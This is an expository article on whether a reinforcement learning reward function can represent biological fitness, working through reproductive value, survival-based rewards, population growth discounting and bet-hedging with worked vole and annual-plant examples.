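# Can a reinforcement learning reward function capture biological fitness? Fitness rewards and intrinsic objectives such as empowerment

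## Fitness, reward and three separate questions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. Biological fitness is success in leaving descendants or copies of one's genes. The two ideas are similar in that a learning agent repeats behaviour that brought it reward, and traits that brought their bearers offspring become more common in a population over the generations. Because of this similarity, one might treat fitness as the reward of living things and expect an artificial agent rewarded for fitness to behave like a well-adapted animal.

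Researchers have proposed several ways to write such a reward, beginning with a plain count of offspring. Other researchers leave offspring out and propose objectives that an agent can compute from its own experience. One is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Comparing these proposals requires some vocabulary from both biology and reinforcement learning.

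### A vole as a learning agent

Suppose a vole leaves its burrow every day to feed. Its state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, including where it is, how hungry it is and whether a hawk is overhead. Its actions are the things it can do in that state, such as feeding under the hedge or going out into the meadow. A policy assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The reward function gives the vole a number at each step. We will assume for now that it gives 1 for every portion of food.

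A Markov decision process describes the whole problem mathematically. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward function and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If last week's meals affect the vole's chance of starving today, the state must include its fat reserves.

What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, the average over all the ways its luck might turn out of

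G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards to come. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a portion of food tomorrow counts for nine tenths of a portion today. The value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there under its policy.

Some invented numbers show how these parts fit together. Under the hedge the vole finds one portion a day, and each day a hawk kills it with probability 0.02. In the meadow it finds two portions a day, with a daily risk of 0.10. It eats before the hawk arrives, and a dead vole receives nothing more. If it always feeds in the same place, its value v satisfies

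v = r + γpv, and so v = r / (1 − γp)

where r is the daily food and p the daily chance of survival. With γ = 0.9 the hedge is worth about 8.5 and the meadow about 10.5, so the best policy is to feed in the meadow. Without discounting (γ = 1) the hedge is worth 50 and the meadow 20. The reward function is the same in both cases, but the best behaviour is not.

A real learner does not know these probabilities. Many algorithms start with a guess at the value of each state. After every step, they move the guess for the state just left a little towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. States that lead to food, such as the path to the meadow, thus acquire a high value even though they bring no reward themselves.

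### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. The hypothesis is that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose can be well described as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's dogmas and recommends openness to other ways of describing goals. The "reward-is-enough" hypothesis of Silver and colleagues is a bolder claim, that intelligence itself can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes it. Sutton's older and narrower hypothesis matters more for fitness because it concerns only whether a reward can express a given goal.

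Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that reward gets its meaning from the preferences it represents, that is, from how it orders ways of behaving. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Giving the vole 10 per portion instead of 1 leaves the order unchanged, but adding a constant can change it. If the vole also receives 1 for every day on which it feeds, then at γ = 0.9 the value of the hedge rises to about 16.9 and that of the meadow only to 15.8. The hedge now ranks above the meadow because the vole lives longer there and collects the bonus on more days.

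Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They start from preferences over histories, a history being a sequence of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their five conditions are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for rational choice under risk:

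- Completeness: any two gambles are comparable, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: whoever prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some odds between A and C are exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee a number for every whole history. One can always turn that number into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the change in the number since the step before, but to calculate such a reward one may need a complete memory of the past. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this need. It requires that putting the same event in front of two possible futures shrinks the difference between them by a factor that depends on that event alone. The worth u of a history then splits into the reward for its first event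 t and the discounted worth of the rest, h:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The resulting reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the agent's latest experience, and it is fixed except for its scale.

Some simple-looking goals fail the test. In one counterexample that Bowling and colleagues discuss, the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in two states. For the vole, leaving the hawk aside, this could mean feeding in one place in the morning and the other in the evening. If the hedge and meadow give rewards h₁ and m₁ in the morning and h₂ and m₂ in the evening, the acceptable routines earn h₁ + m₂ and m₁ + h₂, while the unacceptable ones earn h₁ + h₂ and m₁ + m₂. Both pairs add up to the same sum, so the acceptable routines cannot both earn more than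 the unacceptable ones. Enlarging the state to record where the vole fed in the morning fixes this. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* raises a deeper objection, offering proofs that no single-number Markov reward can express certain natural tasks, including some with several objectives or an aversion to risk. The two results are compatible, since Bowling and colleagues trace their examples of such goals to the violation of an axiom.

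Their paper also distinguishes two sources of a goal. The agent may hold the goal itself and can then compute the reward from what it observes, or a designer who observes other things may hold the goal and send the agent a signal. Fitness looks more like the designer's goal, because a vole never observes how many grandchildren it has, except that nobody holds this goal. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, stress that evolution is not directed at any purpose. A biologist can draw up the ranking by fitness afterwards.

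### What fitness counts

Biologists use the word "fitness" for several quantities. Suppose the vole breeds once, after thirty days, and has a litter of four if it feeds under the hedge or six if it feeds in the meadow, where it eats better. The chance of living that long is about 0.55 under the hedge and 0.04 in the meadow. Expected fitness, the average number of offspring under a policy, is therefore about 2.2 for the hedge and 0.25 for the meadow. Realised fitness is the number of offspring a particular vole actually leaves, which is six for a meadow vole that survives to breed and zero for almost half of the hedge voles. Reinforcement learning maximises an expectation, so expected fitness is the natural quantity to compare with a return. Expected fitness counts all offspring equally, but biologists can correct for differences between them using reproductive value, the expected future contribution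 of an individual in a given state.

Biologists can also measure fitness by counting copies of genes instead of offspring. A vole that dies raising the alarm may leave no offspring but still increase the number of copies of its genes, if the alarm saves enough of its sisters. The usual measure is inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related.

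Absolute fitness is the number of offspring or gene copies left, and relative fitness compares that number with that of others in the population. If hedge feeders leave 2.2 young on average and all other voles leave 3, hedge feeders become a smaller share of the population, even if there are more of them than before. Evolution is a change in the shares of different types within a population, so a policy can have high absolute fitness and still be in the process of being replaced by others.

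Under any of these measures, selection works differently from a reward signal. A vole that feeds in the meadow is not corrected during its life for its poor prospects; voles with its habits become rarer. Hamidi and Deacon describe evolution as working with a minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age, which many different designs can meet. That captures how loosely selection specifies a solution, but it leaves out that, among animals that survive to breed, those with more surviving young still spread their traits faster.

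### Evolutionary reasons and motives

Biologists can explain why the vole eats in two ways, and both can be true at once. The proximate explanation names a motive at work in the animal now, which is that it is hungry and the food tastes good. The ultimate explanation gives the evolutionary reason animals with that motive exist, which is that the vole's ancestors left more descendants than voles with weaker appetites did. This doesn't require the vole to want descendants or to represent them in any way.

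Experimenters can test for motives. Abel and Ho describe a standard method called reward devaluation, in which an outcome stops being rewarding. For example, the experimenter might move the water in a maze to a new place. A rat that soon stops running to the old place was acting on a goal, while one that keeps going there was acting on habit. Experimenters can't find an evolutionary reason by running a similar test on a single animal, because that reason is a fact about the animal's ancestors.

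### Primary, learned and intrinsic reward

Reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to motives. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, match it to what psychologists call primary reward, which is present from the start of life because it evolved. The value function corresponds to secondary reward, which is learned. If the vole often finds food near a certain smell, the smell becomes rewarding because it predicts food.

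Exploration did not fit the psychologist Clark Hull's view that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Two findings suggest that these animals had not simply learned to associate exploring with food or safety. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of an association, and exploration stays attractive without further pairing, whereas a learned reward fades when the thing it predicts stops coming. Singh and colleagues conclude that the motive to explore is itself built in. They also infer that evolution made exploration pleasant because it helped animals reproduce, which is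 likely, but these experiments do not test it.

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when an animal does it for its own sake, and extrinsically motivated when it does it for a specific outcome such as food. Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show reward coming from the environment, but an animal's reward signals arise in its brain, even when the food is outside. Singh and colleagues therefore redraw the diagram so that the learning agent is only the part that makes decisions. Around it is an internal environment, which includes the muscles and the systems that generate reward signals, and around that is the external world. All reward signals come from the internal environment, for food as well as for curiosity, so "intrinsic" does not mean "coming from inside the animal". Both kinds of reward also depend on the animal's internal state and the external world. Food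 is less rewarding to a vole that has just eaten, and a puzzle holds a monkey's attention partly because of how the puzzle is made.

Singh and colleagues treat the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic reward as one of degree, depending on how directly the rewarding behaviour contributes to reproductive success. Eating contributes fairly directly and play much less so, with no sharp line between them. In a narrower, technical sense, an intrinsic objective is one that the agent computes from its own experience and capacities, without a task reward set from outside. Empowerment is an example.

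### Three questions about fitness as a reward

With these distinctions in hand, the idea that fitness is a reward breaks up into three questions that writers often run together.

The question of representation is whether a reward function can rank ways of behaving in the same order as fitness does. It can be answered mathematically, without studying any animal or learning process. The answer may depend on how fitness is measured, because the number of young a vole has is a sum over its life, whereas its relative fitness also depends on other voles' litters, including ones it never encounters.

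Whether an agent trained on that reward would become fit is a question about learning. The answer can be no even where the ranking is perfect, because an agent with one short life may not find the best policy in time. A vole rewarded only at the birth of its litter would go thirty days without a signal, and in the meadow the hawk would usually kill it before then. In the simulations in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), many reward functions led learning agents to higher fitness than the best reward based on fitness alone.

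Whether evolved animals carry such a reward is a question for biology. They may not, even if the reward exists and works, because selection preserves any motive that has led to descendants, whether or not the motive is about fitness. Voles that like food and fear open ground can be very fit without any reward for fitness itself. It is hard to infer from animals' behaviour which rewards they do carry. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) observes that, if the reward hypothesis applies to people, evolution shaped our reward signals over millions of years, but it is not obvious on what basis our bodies generate them.

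## Expected offspring as a reward

The most direct way to turn fitness into a reward is to give the agent 1 for every offspring and 0 for everything else. Death is a terminal state, so no reward follows it. If the discount factor γ is 1, the return is the number of offspring the agent has in its lifetime. When fitness is measured by that number, the expected return equals expected fitness, so both rank policies in the same order.

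Later births still count for less than early ones, because the animal may not live to have them. Suppose an animal has b offspring each year and then survives to the next breeding season with probability s. Its value v at the start of a season satisfies

v = b + sv, and so v = b / (1 − s)

This is the equation for the feeding vole with births in place of food and γ = 1. The survival probability s takes the place of the discount factor. At s = 0.8, a birth next year adds 0.8 to the value and a birth ten years from now adds about 0.11. Unlike an ordinary discount factor, s depends on what the animal does. A vole that moves from the hedge to the meadow lowers s and therefore the value of all its future litters. Using one fixed γ for every policy cannot reproduce this effect.

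### Reproductive value as a value function

The geneticist Ronald Fisher introduced reproductive value by asking how much people of a given age will contribute, on average, to the ancestry of future generations, a definition that *A model of the effect of uncertainty* (2014) quotes in full. In the simplest version, biologists count only the animal's own offspring. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, define the reproductive value V(x, t) as the expected number of surviving offspring that an organism in state x at time t will produce from then on. They find it from two equations:

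H(x, t; u) = B(x, t; u) + E[V(next state, t + 1)]

V(x, t) = the largest H(x, t; u) over all actions u

Here B is the expected number of offspring that the organism produces during this step under action u and that survive to the end of the step. E is the average over the states the action may lead to, and a dead organism has value 0. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pair of equations the Bellman equation, where B is the reward and reproductive value is the value function of the best policy. *A theoretical model for host-controlled regulation of symbiont density* includes survival as a separate factor, so the value of an action is B plus the probability of survival times the future value.

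The two fields use the equation differently. A learning agent estimates values from its own experience, while a biologist calculates them from known probabilities to find what the best-adapted animal would do. The calculation doesn't explain how the animal comes to behave that way. *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods* (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, 2019) combines the two approaches to study how evolution and development each contribute to solving such problems.

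### Dynamic models in behavioural ecology

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals survive and reproduce, have used this equation since the 1980s. They needed a way to compare different kinds of outcomes, such as the benefit of a meal and the danger from a hawk. In 1986 John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, and also Marc Mangel and Colin Clark, proposed expected future reproduction as a common currency.

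McNamara and colleagues illustrate it with a vole deciding whether to leave cover for a piece of food. If it stays, its energy reserves fall by one unit. If it goes, a predator kills it with probability z, and otherwise it comes back with the food. It should go if

V(with food) − V(without food) > z × V(with food)

The left side is the value of the food in future offspring. The right side is the probability of death, z, times all the future offspring the vole would lose by dying. Suppose z is 0.1. A hungry vole might expect 1 future offspring without the food and 2 with it. The food then adds 1 and the risk of death subtracts 0.2, so the vole should go. A well-fed vole might expect 2.8 without the food and 3 with it. The food then adds only 0.2 and the risk subtracts 0.3, so it should stay.

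The same comparison gives the highest risk worth taking for a meal, 1 − V(without food) / V(with food). It is 50% for the hungry vole and about 7% for the well-fed one. *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain* uses this maximum risk to measure the strength of an animal's urge to put on fat. A reward function that gave a fixed amount per meal would not reflect this difference between the voles.

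Modellers compute the values by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of a period and works backwards. For example, a small bird may need more than a certain amount of fat at dusk to live through the night. Its reproductive value at dusk is 0 if it has too little fat and some fixed number K if it has enough. The modeller uses these values to find the best action and the reproductive value for every level of fat one step before dusk, then repeats the calculation for each earlier step back to dawn. This produces a policy that gives an action for every level of fat and every time of day. Modellers often then run a forward simulation of animals that use the policy. *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter* applies the method to a bird of 10 to 13 grams that can also save energy by letting its body temperature drop.

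Houston and McNamara published a model of this kind in 1993 to explain how much fat small birds carry in winter. Fat protects a bird from starving at night or in bad weather, but the bird risks meeting predators while collecting food. Earlier work by McNamara had shown that this risk alone could not explain why birds stay below their maximum weight. If the danger did not depend on how fat a bird was, birds following the best long-term policy would sometimes reach every possible level of fat, including the highest. Real birds do not, which suggests that being fat is itself dangerous. A heavier bird uses more energy in flight, so it must feed longer in the open, and it is probably slower to escape.

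With these costs included, the models predict that far fewer birds starve than are killed by predators. Starvation still matters to their behaviour, because it is rare only when birds take enough risks to avoid it. In another of McNamara's models, animals divide their time between a poor, safe food source and a rich, dangerous one. When the safe source improves slightly, they spend more time there and predators kill fewer of them. But the safe source is still the poorer one, so the animals eat less on average and more of them starve.

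In a related model from 1987, a male bird spends the day choosing between feeding and singing to attract a mate. Because food is unpredictable, the best policy is to reach the fat level needed for the night well before dusk, then sing until dark. The energy needed overnight is also unpredictable, so the bird stores enough for a night that uses a lot, usually wakes with fat to spare, and sings until it has used up the surplus. The model produces dawn and dusk choruses even if food is equally easy to find and females are equally easy to attract at every hour.

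Other predictions have failed. For example, the theory predicts that a bird should choose a more variable food source if its average intake will not get it through the night. McNamara and colleagues report that experiments do not support this. They argue that a laboratory animal cannot know that the experimenter will keep the options constant, and that its behaviour evolved in a much richer world. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a failed prediction may mean only that the modeller described the wrong environment.

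Houston, Fromhage and McNamara (2024), in *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*, still recommend reproductive value as the common measure for comparing an action's effects on energy, injury, death and reproduction. This leaves open what V should count, and lifetime offspring is not always the right choice.

### The safe and the risky breeder

Suppose a safe female has 1 daughter a year and survives to the next year with probability 0.8, while a risky female has 2 daughters a year and survives with probability 0.5. We count only daughters, and those who survive their first year begin breeding in the next. By the formula above, a safe female has 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 daughters in her life and a risky one has 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4. A reward of 1 per daughter therefore favours the safe policy.

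If the population can grow freely, every daughter survives to breed. A safe female has an average of 1 daughter a year and a 0.8 chance of surviving the year, so her type grows by a factor of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 a year. A risky female has an average of 2 daughters and a 0.5 chance of surviving, so her type grows by a factor of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If each type started with one female, there would be about 357 safe females and 9,537 risky ones after ten years. The risky type outgrows the safe type, although its females have fewer daughters on average over their lifetimes, because the daughters are born sooner and have daughters of their own.

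No population grows like this for long. Suppose that, because of crowding, only one daughter in five of either type survives to breed. The safe type's growth factor is now 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 = 1, so its numbers stay constant. The risky type's growth factor is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 = 0.9, so it dies out.

| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Daughters per year | 1 | 2 |
| Yearly survival | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Daughters in a lifetime | 5 | 4 |
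| Yearly growth if all daughters survive | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Yearly growth if one daughter in five survives | 1.0 | 0.9 |

When three in ten daughters survive, both types grow by 10% a year. The safe policy is better if fewer survive, and the risky policy is better if more do.

Discounting births by age can correct the reward. McNamara and colleagues define fitness as a type's long-run growth factor, λ. They show that the best policy maximises a discounted total of births, found by dividing the births at age k by λ to the power k, where λ is the growth factor under the best policy. In the freely growing population, λ is 2.5. With this discount, the safe female's lifetime total falls from 5 to about 0.59 and the risky female's from 4 to 1, so the risky policy now earns the higher reward. In a population of constant size, λ is 1, so the plain count of births is correct. The formula is circular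 because finding the best policy requires its growth factor, but a modeller can solve for both together.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, express the same result as a rate. In life history theory, which studies the timing of growth, reproduction and death, the discount rate is the death rate plus the population growth rate. Later offspring count for less because the animal may die before having them and because, in a growing population, they make up a smaller share of the total. The paper notes that reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience.

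The result also depends on how crowding acts. If it kills adults and young alike, leaving two in five of those that would otherwise have lived, the growth of the risky type falls from 2.5 to 1 and that of the safe type from 1.8 to 0.72. The risky policy wins even though the population is constant. A plain count of births that survive the first year gives the right answer here too, as long as the modeller includes the extra deaths in the survival probabilities. The totals are again 0.59 for the safe policy and 1 for the risky one, because the extra deaths have the same effect as the earlier discount for growth.

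The correct discount thus depends on facts about the population that a female does not observe. She may know how many daughters she has had, but not what share of all daughters will live to breed or how fast the population is growing. Two females with identical experiences could therefore need different discounts. Selection might build in a discount that suited the conditions their ancestors usually met, or make them respond to signs of crowding, but either solution would rely on a guess about the present population.

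An animal's choices are not a safe guide to this discount either. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that death rates alone predict discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in people and animals. They suggest that other causes, such as the time lost to waiting, account for much of the observed impatience. All these calculations assume that one year is like another. Good and bad years that affect the whole population at once require a different kind of average.

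### Which offspring, and when to count them

A reward for offspring must also specify when they count. If the agent is rewarded when its young are born, it gains nothing by feeding them and should start the next litter at once. Rewarding the agent only for young that survive to independence solves this, but it further delays a reward that is already rare and late for a vole that waits thirty days to breed.

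A designer might therefore reward something more frequent, such as food. In *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, Teichmann, Alonso and Broom derive the value of prey to a predator from the balance of energy gained and spent, and state that this value is not fitness in the usual sense of surviving offspring. In *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, Borgstede objects that the effect of food on fitness varies with the animal's condition, its surroundings and the life cycle of its species, and that any other substitute for fitness has the same weakness. For example, the same meal may add more to the fitness of a hungry vole than to that of a well-fed one.

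Offspring also differ in quality. Suppose a mother can raise four light young, which will leave 1 offspring each, or two heavy ones, which will leave 3 each. A count of offspring favours the light litter by four to two, and a count of grandchildren favours the heavy one by six to four. Borgstede's solution is to weight each offspring by its own reproductive value:

W = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

where c₁ is the number of offspring in the first class, for example light ones, and v₁ is the reproductive value of each. He treats survival as a kind of reproduction, so that a three-year-old that lives another year counts as having produced a four-year-old. One sum then covers both births and survival. He defines the reward for spending a little more time on an activity as the resulting change in W, and proves that, in a population with a stable structure, maximising this reward also maximises fitness.

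To use expected offspring as a reward for a learning agent, the designer needs to know the reproductive value of every kind of offspring. The designer must therefore solve much of the agent's problem before specifying the reward.

Counting grandchildren instead leaves the same difficulty one generation later. Robert Trivers and Dan Willard argued in 1973 that high-quality mothers should produce sons, because a high-quality son can have more offspring than a high-quality daughter. In their theory, mothers pass on their quality to their young and fathers do not. Suppose a high-ranking mother's son will father six young and her daughter will bear four, so that a count of grandchildren favours the son. The daughter's four young inherit her rank and, if half of them are male, will leave five offspring each on average. The son's six young have ordinary mothers and might leave two each. The mother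 would then have twenty great-grandchildren through her daughter and twelve through her son. McNamara and colleagues cite a 1996 analysis by Olof Leimar showing that long-run growth can favour daughters where a count of grandchildren favours sons. In hyenas, too, daughters tend to take a rank similar to their mother's, and high-ranking females have more young.

Biologists count descendants far in the future to avoid having to choose a particular generation. *A model of the effect of uncertainty* defines the value of a mostly self-fertilising roundworm as proportional to its average number of descendants at some distant future time. This definition works well for a biologist with a model of the population, but no event in the worm's life could trigger a reward for those descendants, so any reward it receives while alive has to be a prediction of their number.

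### Rewarding survival alone

Some of these problems disappear if the reward depends only on staying alive, not on offspring. The agent faces danger and hunger every day, so it can learn from such a reward long before it could breed.

In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) proposes that the reward for each step be the logarithm of the probability of surviving it. The probability of surviving a sequence of steps is the product of the probabilities for each step. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which is the form a return requires. The reward is 0 if the agent is certain to survive the step and negative otherwise. It is about −0.11 at a survival probability of 0.9 and about −0.69 at 0.5.

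An agent that maximises this reward does not always maximise its chance of survival. Yoshida proves that the expected return is a lower bound on the logarithm of that chance, so raising the return raises a guaranteed minimum. Suppose one action always leads to a state where the survival probability is 0.5, while another leads with equal chance to a state where it is 0.9 or one where it is 0.2. The second action is better for survival, with an average probability of 0.55. But the logarithm makes the agent more cautious than survival requires, so it would choose the first action, whose expected reward is −0.69, against −0.86 for the second.

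Yoshida tested the reward in a simulated world of nine squares. The agent had a 100-unit battery that lost one unit per step, and one of two objects recharged it by five units. The other was poisonous and halved the probability of surviving the step. The agent had to learn which object was which. Survival was most likely with the battery at 60 and became less likely as the charge moved away from 60 in either direction, so overeating was dangerous too. Agents that acted at random survived at most about 25 steps. The learning agents survived longer as training went on, kept their batteries near 60, and in the typical test run ate no poison.

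The experiment shows that an agent in a very small world can learn to stay alive from this reward. But the agent needed to receive its own survival probability at each step, calculated with a formula that Yoshida had written. An animal does not receive such a number, although Yoshida suggests evolution could supply one. He also says his reward may not be the best for learning quickly.

Survival is a reasonable goal while breeding is impossible. McNamara and colleagues show that, over a long enough winter, the policy that maximises expected offspring in spring approaches the policy with the best long-run survival rate, whatever the rewards in spring. *Trust your gut* also looks for the foraging policy that maximises survival, in a world where animals can starve or be killed by predators.

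A survival reward does not count births, yet selection favors survival only because of the births it makes possible. Suppose the population also includes a third type of female, who never breeds and survives each year with probability 0.9. She lives through 10 breeding seasons on average, compared with 5 for the safe breeder and 2 for the risky one. A reward of 1 per year alive ranks her first, as does Yoshida's reward, although her fitness is zero. The error is just as large for an animal that has had its last offspring and does nothing for its relatives, because it still receives the reward for staying alive when its reproductive value is zero.

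*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding the survival of genes instead of bodies. It argues that this reward would eventually lead agents to discover replication, unless they could live forever.

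## Shared risk, competition and the limits of a single reward number

A reward of 1 per offspring makes an agent's expected return equal its expected number of offspring, and discounting can correct the total for steady population growth. But when good and bad years affect a whole population at once, the expected number of offspring no longer predicts which type of organism will become common, even with discounting.

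### Wet and dry years

Suppose an annual plant, which lives for a single season, must commit to one of two growth behaviours before the rains come. Behaviour W leaves an average of 4 offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry year. For behaviour D, these averages are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely, each year is independent of the last, and the whole lineage experiences the same weather. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) studies a model of this kind, in which the wrong behaviour for the year generally still leaves a few offspring.

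A plant's expected number of offspring is 2.1 whether it plays W, plays D or flips a coin between them. But a lineage that always plays W multiplies by 4 in a wet year and by 0.2 in a dry one. One year of each leaves it at 0.8 of its former size, or a factor of about 0.89 a year, so the lineage shrinks in the long run. If each plant flips its own coin, about half the lineage suits the weather each year, and the lineage grows 2.1-fold in both wet and dry years.

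| | Growth in a wet year | Growth in a dry year | Expected offspring per plant | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plants play W | 4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| All plants play D | 0.2 | 4 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| Each plant flips a coin | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The last column is geometric mean fitness. To find it, multiply the growth factors of n years and take the nth root, or equivalently average their logarithms:

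ln G = average of ln λ

where λ is the growth factor of a single year and G is the long-run factor. For W the average is (ln 4 + ln 0.2) / 2, or about −0.11. For the coin flip it is ln 2.1, or about 0.74.

Counting expected descendants many generations ahead does not reveal the difference. After twenty years, both the W lineage and the coin-flipping lineage have an expected size of 2.1²⁰, or about 2.8 million, times their starting size. More than a third of the W lineage's expected size comes from the possibility of twenty wet years in a row, which has a chance of about one in a million. The W lineage ends up larger than the coin-flipping one in only about 6 of every 1,000 twenty-year runs.

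Making the plants cautious does not help either. A W plant and a coin-flipping plant both have an even chance of suiting the year, so their offspring numbers have the same probability distribution as well as the same mean. The two policies therefore have equal value under any reward that depends only on a plant's own offspring. They differ in how the fates of relatives are linked, since all the plants in a W lineage fail in the same year.

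### Bet-hedging

*Non-genetic variability* (2020) traces the mathematics to Kelly's 1956 work on gambling. When a gambler bets a share of their money on every race, the returns multiply together, and Kelly saw that the long-term outcome depends on the average logarithm of the returns rather than the average return. Biologists reached the same result while trying to explain why some seeds of annual plants do not germinate. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* recounts that Cohen proposed the plants were spreading their risk. Seeds that stay in the soil produce nothing this year, but they survive if the year is bad.

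Biologists call this bet-hedging. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines it strictly, as a strategy that raises geometric mean fitness and lowers arithmetic mean fitness. The coin flip above doesn't qualify, because it doesn't reduce the expected number of offspring, but it does qualify when the odds are uneven. If seven years in ten are wet, a W plant has an expected 2.86 offspring and a D plant only 1.34, so a reward for offspring favours W. But the lineage grows fastest if about 72% of its plants are W and the rest are D. This mix lowers the expected number of offspring per plant to 2.44, but gives a long-run growth factor of 2.28 a year, compared with 1.63 if all the plants are W.

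This is diversifying bet-hedging, in which members of the same lineage do different things, whereas in conservative bet-hedging they all do the same safe thing. For example, a third behaviour that leaves 1.5 offspring every year has a lower average than W but a higher long-run growth factor, 1.5 against 0.89. A reward could encourage the safe behaviour by giving each plant the logarithm of the average number of offspring that its behaviour leaves in that year's weather. Using the logarithm of the plant's own number of offspring would not work, because a plant with none would receive minus infinity. Under the reward based on the average, W, D and the coin flip would still have the same expected reward.

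### Risks that strike individuals separately

The problem disappears if each seed lands in its own patch of ground, and each patch is wet or dry independently of the others. Each year, about half the plants in a large W lineage then get good weather, so the lineage grows 2.1-fold and expected offspring is the right measure.

Most real risks are partly shared. If the W lineage spreads its seeds evenly over two valleys with independent weather, both valleys are wet in a quarter of years, both are dry in another quarter, and only one is wet in the remaining half. The lineage's long-run growth factor rises from 0.89 to about 1.37. The best reward for a seed therefore depends on where its relatives are growing.

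Variable results can even be an advantage when they affect individuals separately. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated the evolution of animals that could gamble on their short-term payoffs. A gamble raises the expected number of offspring if fitness rises faster and faster with the payoff, as it might for an animal that can breed only after an unusually good season. In the simulations, gambling evolved where individuals' fortunes were less closely correlated.

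### No reward singles out the coin flip

For shared weather, no Markov reward, whether based on offspring or something else, can make flipping a coin the only best policy for each plant. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only optimal actions in every state. If W and D are both optimal, so are always playing W, always playing D and every mixture of the two. If only one is optimal, a coin flip picks the wrong action half the time. Their example is rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each move with equal probability the only best policy.

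It follows that a finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy with no randomness. The plant's expected reward from flipping a coin is the average of the rewards for W and D, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

A designer can get around the theorem by adding a random signal to the state, such as the seed's position in its pod. The policy "W in the upper half, D in the lower half" is deterministic, and a reward of 1 for following it would make it the only optimal policy. But the designer would then be rewarding seeds for following a signal that doesn't affect their expected number of offspring. Selection can produce the same behaviour without a reward, by favouring a gene that randomises how the plant develops.

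### The lineage as the decision-maker

The problem can also be solved by treating the whole lineage as the agent. Its action is the share q of its seeds that play W, and its reward each year is the logarithm of its growth factor:

- in a wet year, ln(0.2 + 3.8q)
- in a dry year, ln(4 − 3.8q)

The yearly rewards add up to the logarithm of total growth, so the expected return ranks policies by geometric mean fitness. The best policy is q = ½ every year, which is deterministic for the lineage even though each plant behaves randomly.

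No lineage makes decisions in this sense, so the reward would have to go to individual plants. One way is to reward each plant for its contribution to the logarithm of growth, which is its number of offspring divided by the lineage's average that year. If all the others play W, a W plant receives 1 every year. A D plant receives 0.05 in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, or about 10 on average, so a plant gains by switching to D. At an even split, both behaviours receive 1 on average and no plant gains by switching. This reward pushes the lineage towards the right mixture, but calculating it requires knowing how many offspring all of a plant's relatives had.

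Logarithmic growth is also the right measure only if the lineage is large enough, and lasts long enough, for good and bad luck to average out. Suppose one type grows by a steady 2% a year, while another multiplies by 3 in good years and by 0.4 in bad ones, with good and bad years equally likely. The second has the higher geometric mean, about 1.10. But if it starts with ten plants, there is a one in eight chance that its first three years are all bad, which would reduce it to less than one plant. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* emphasises that maximising the probability of survival is not equivalent to maximising geometric mean fitness or to minimising its variance.

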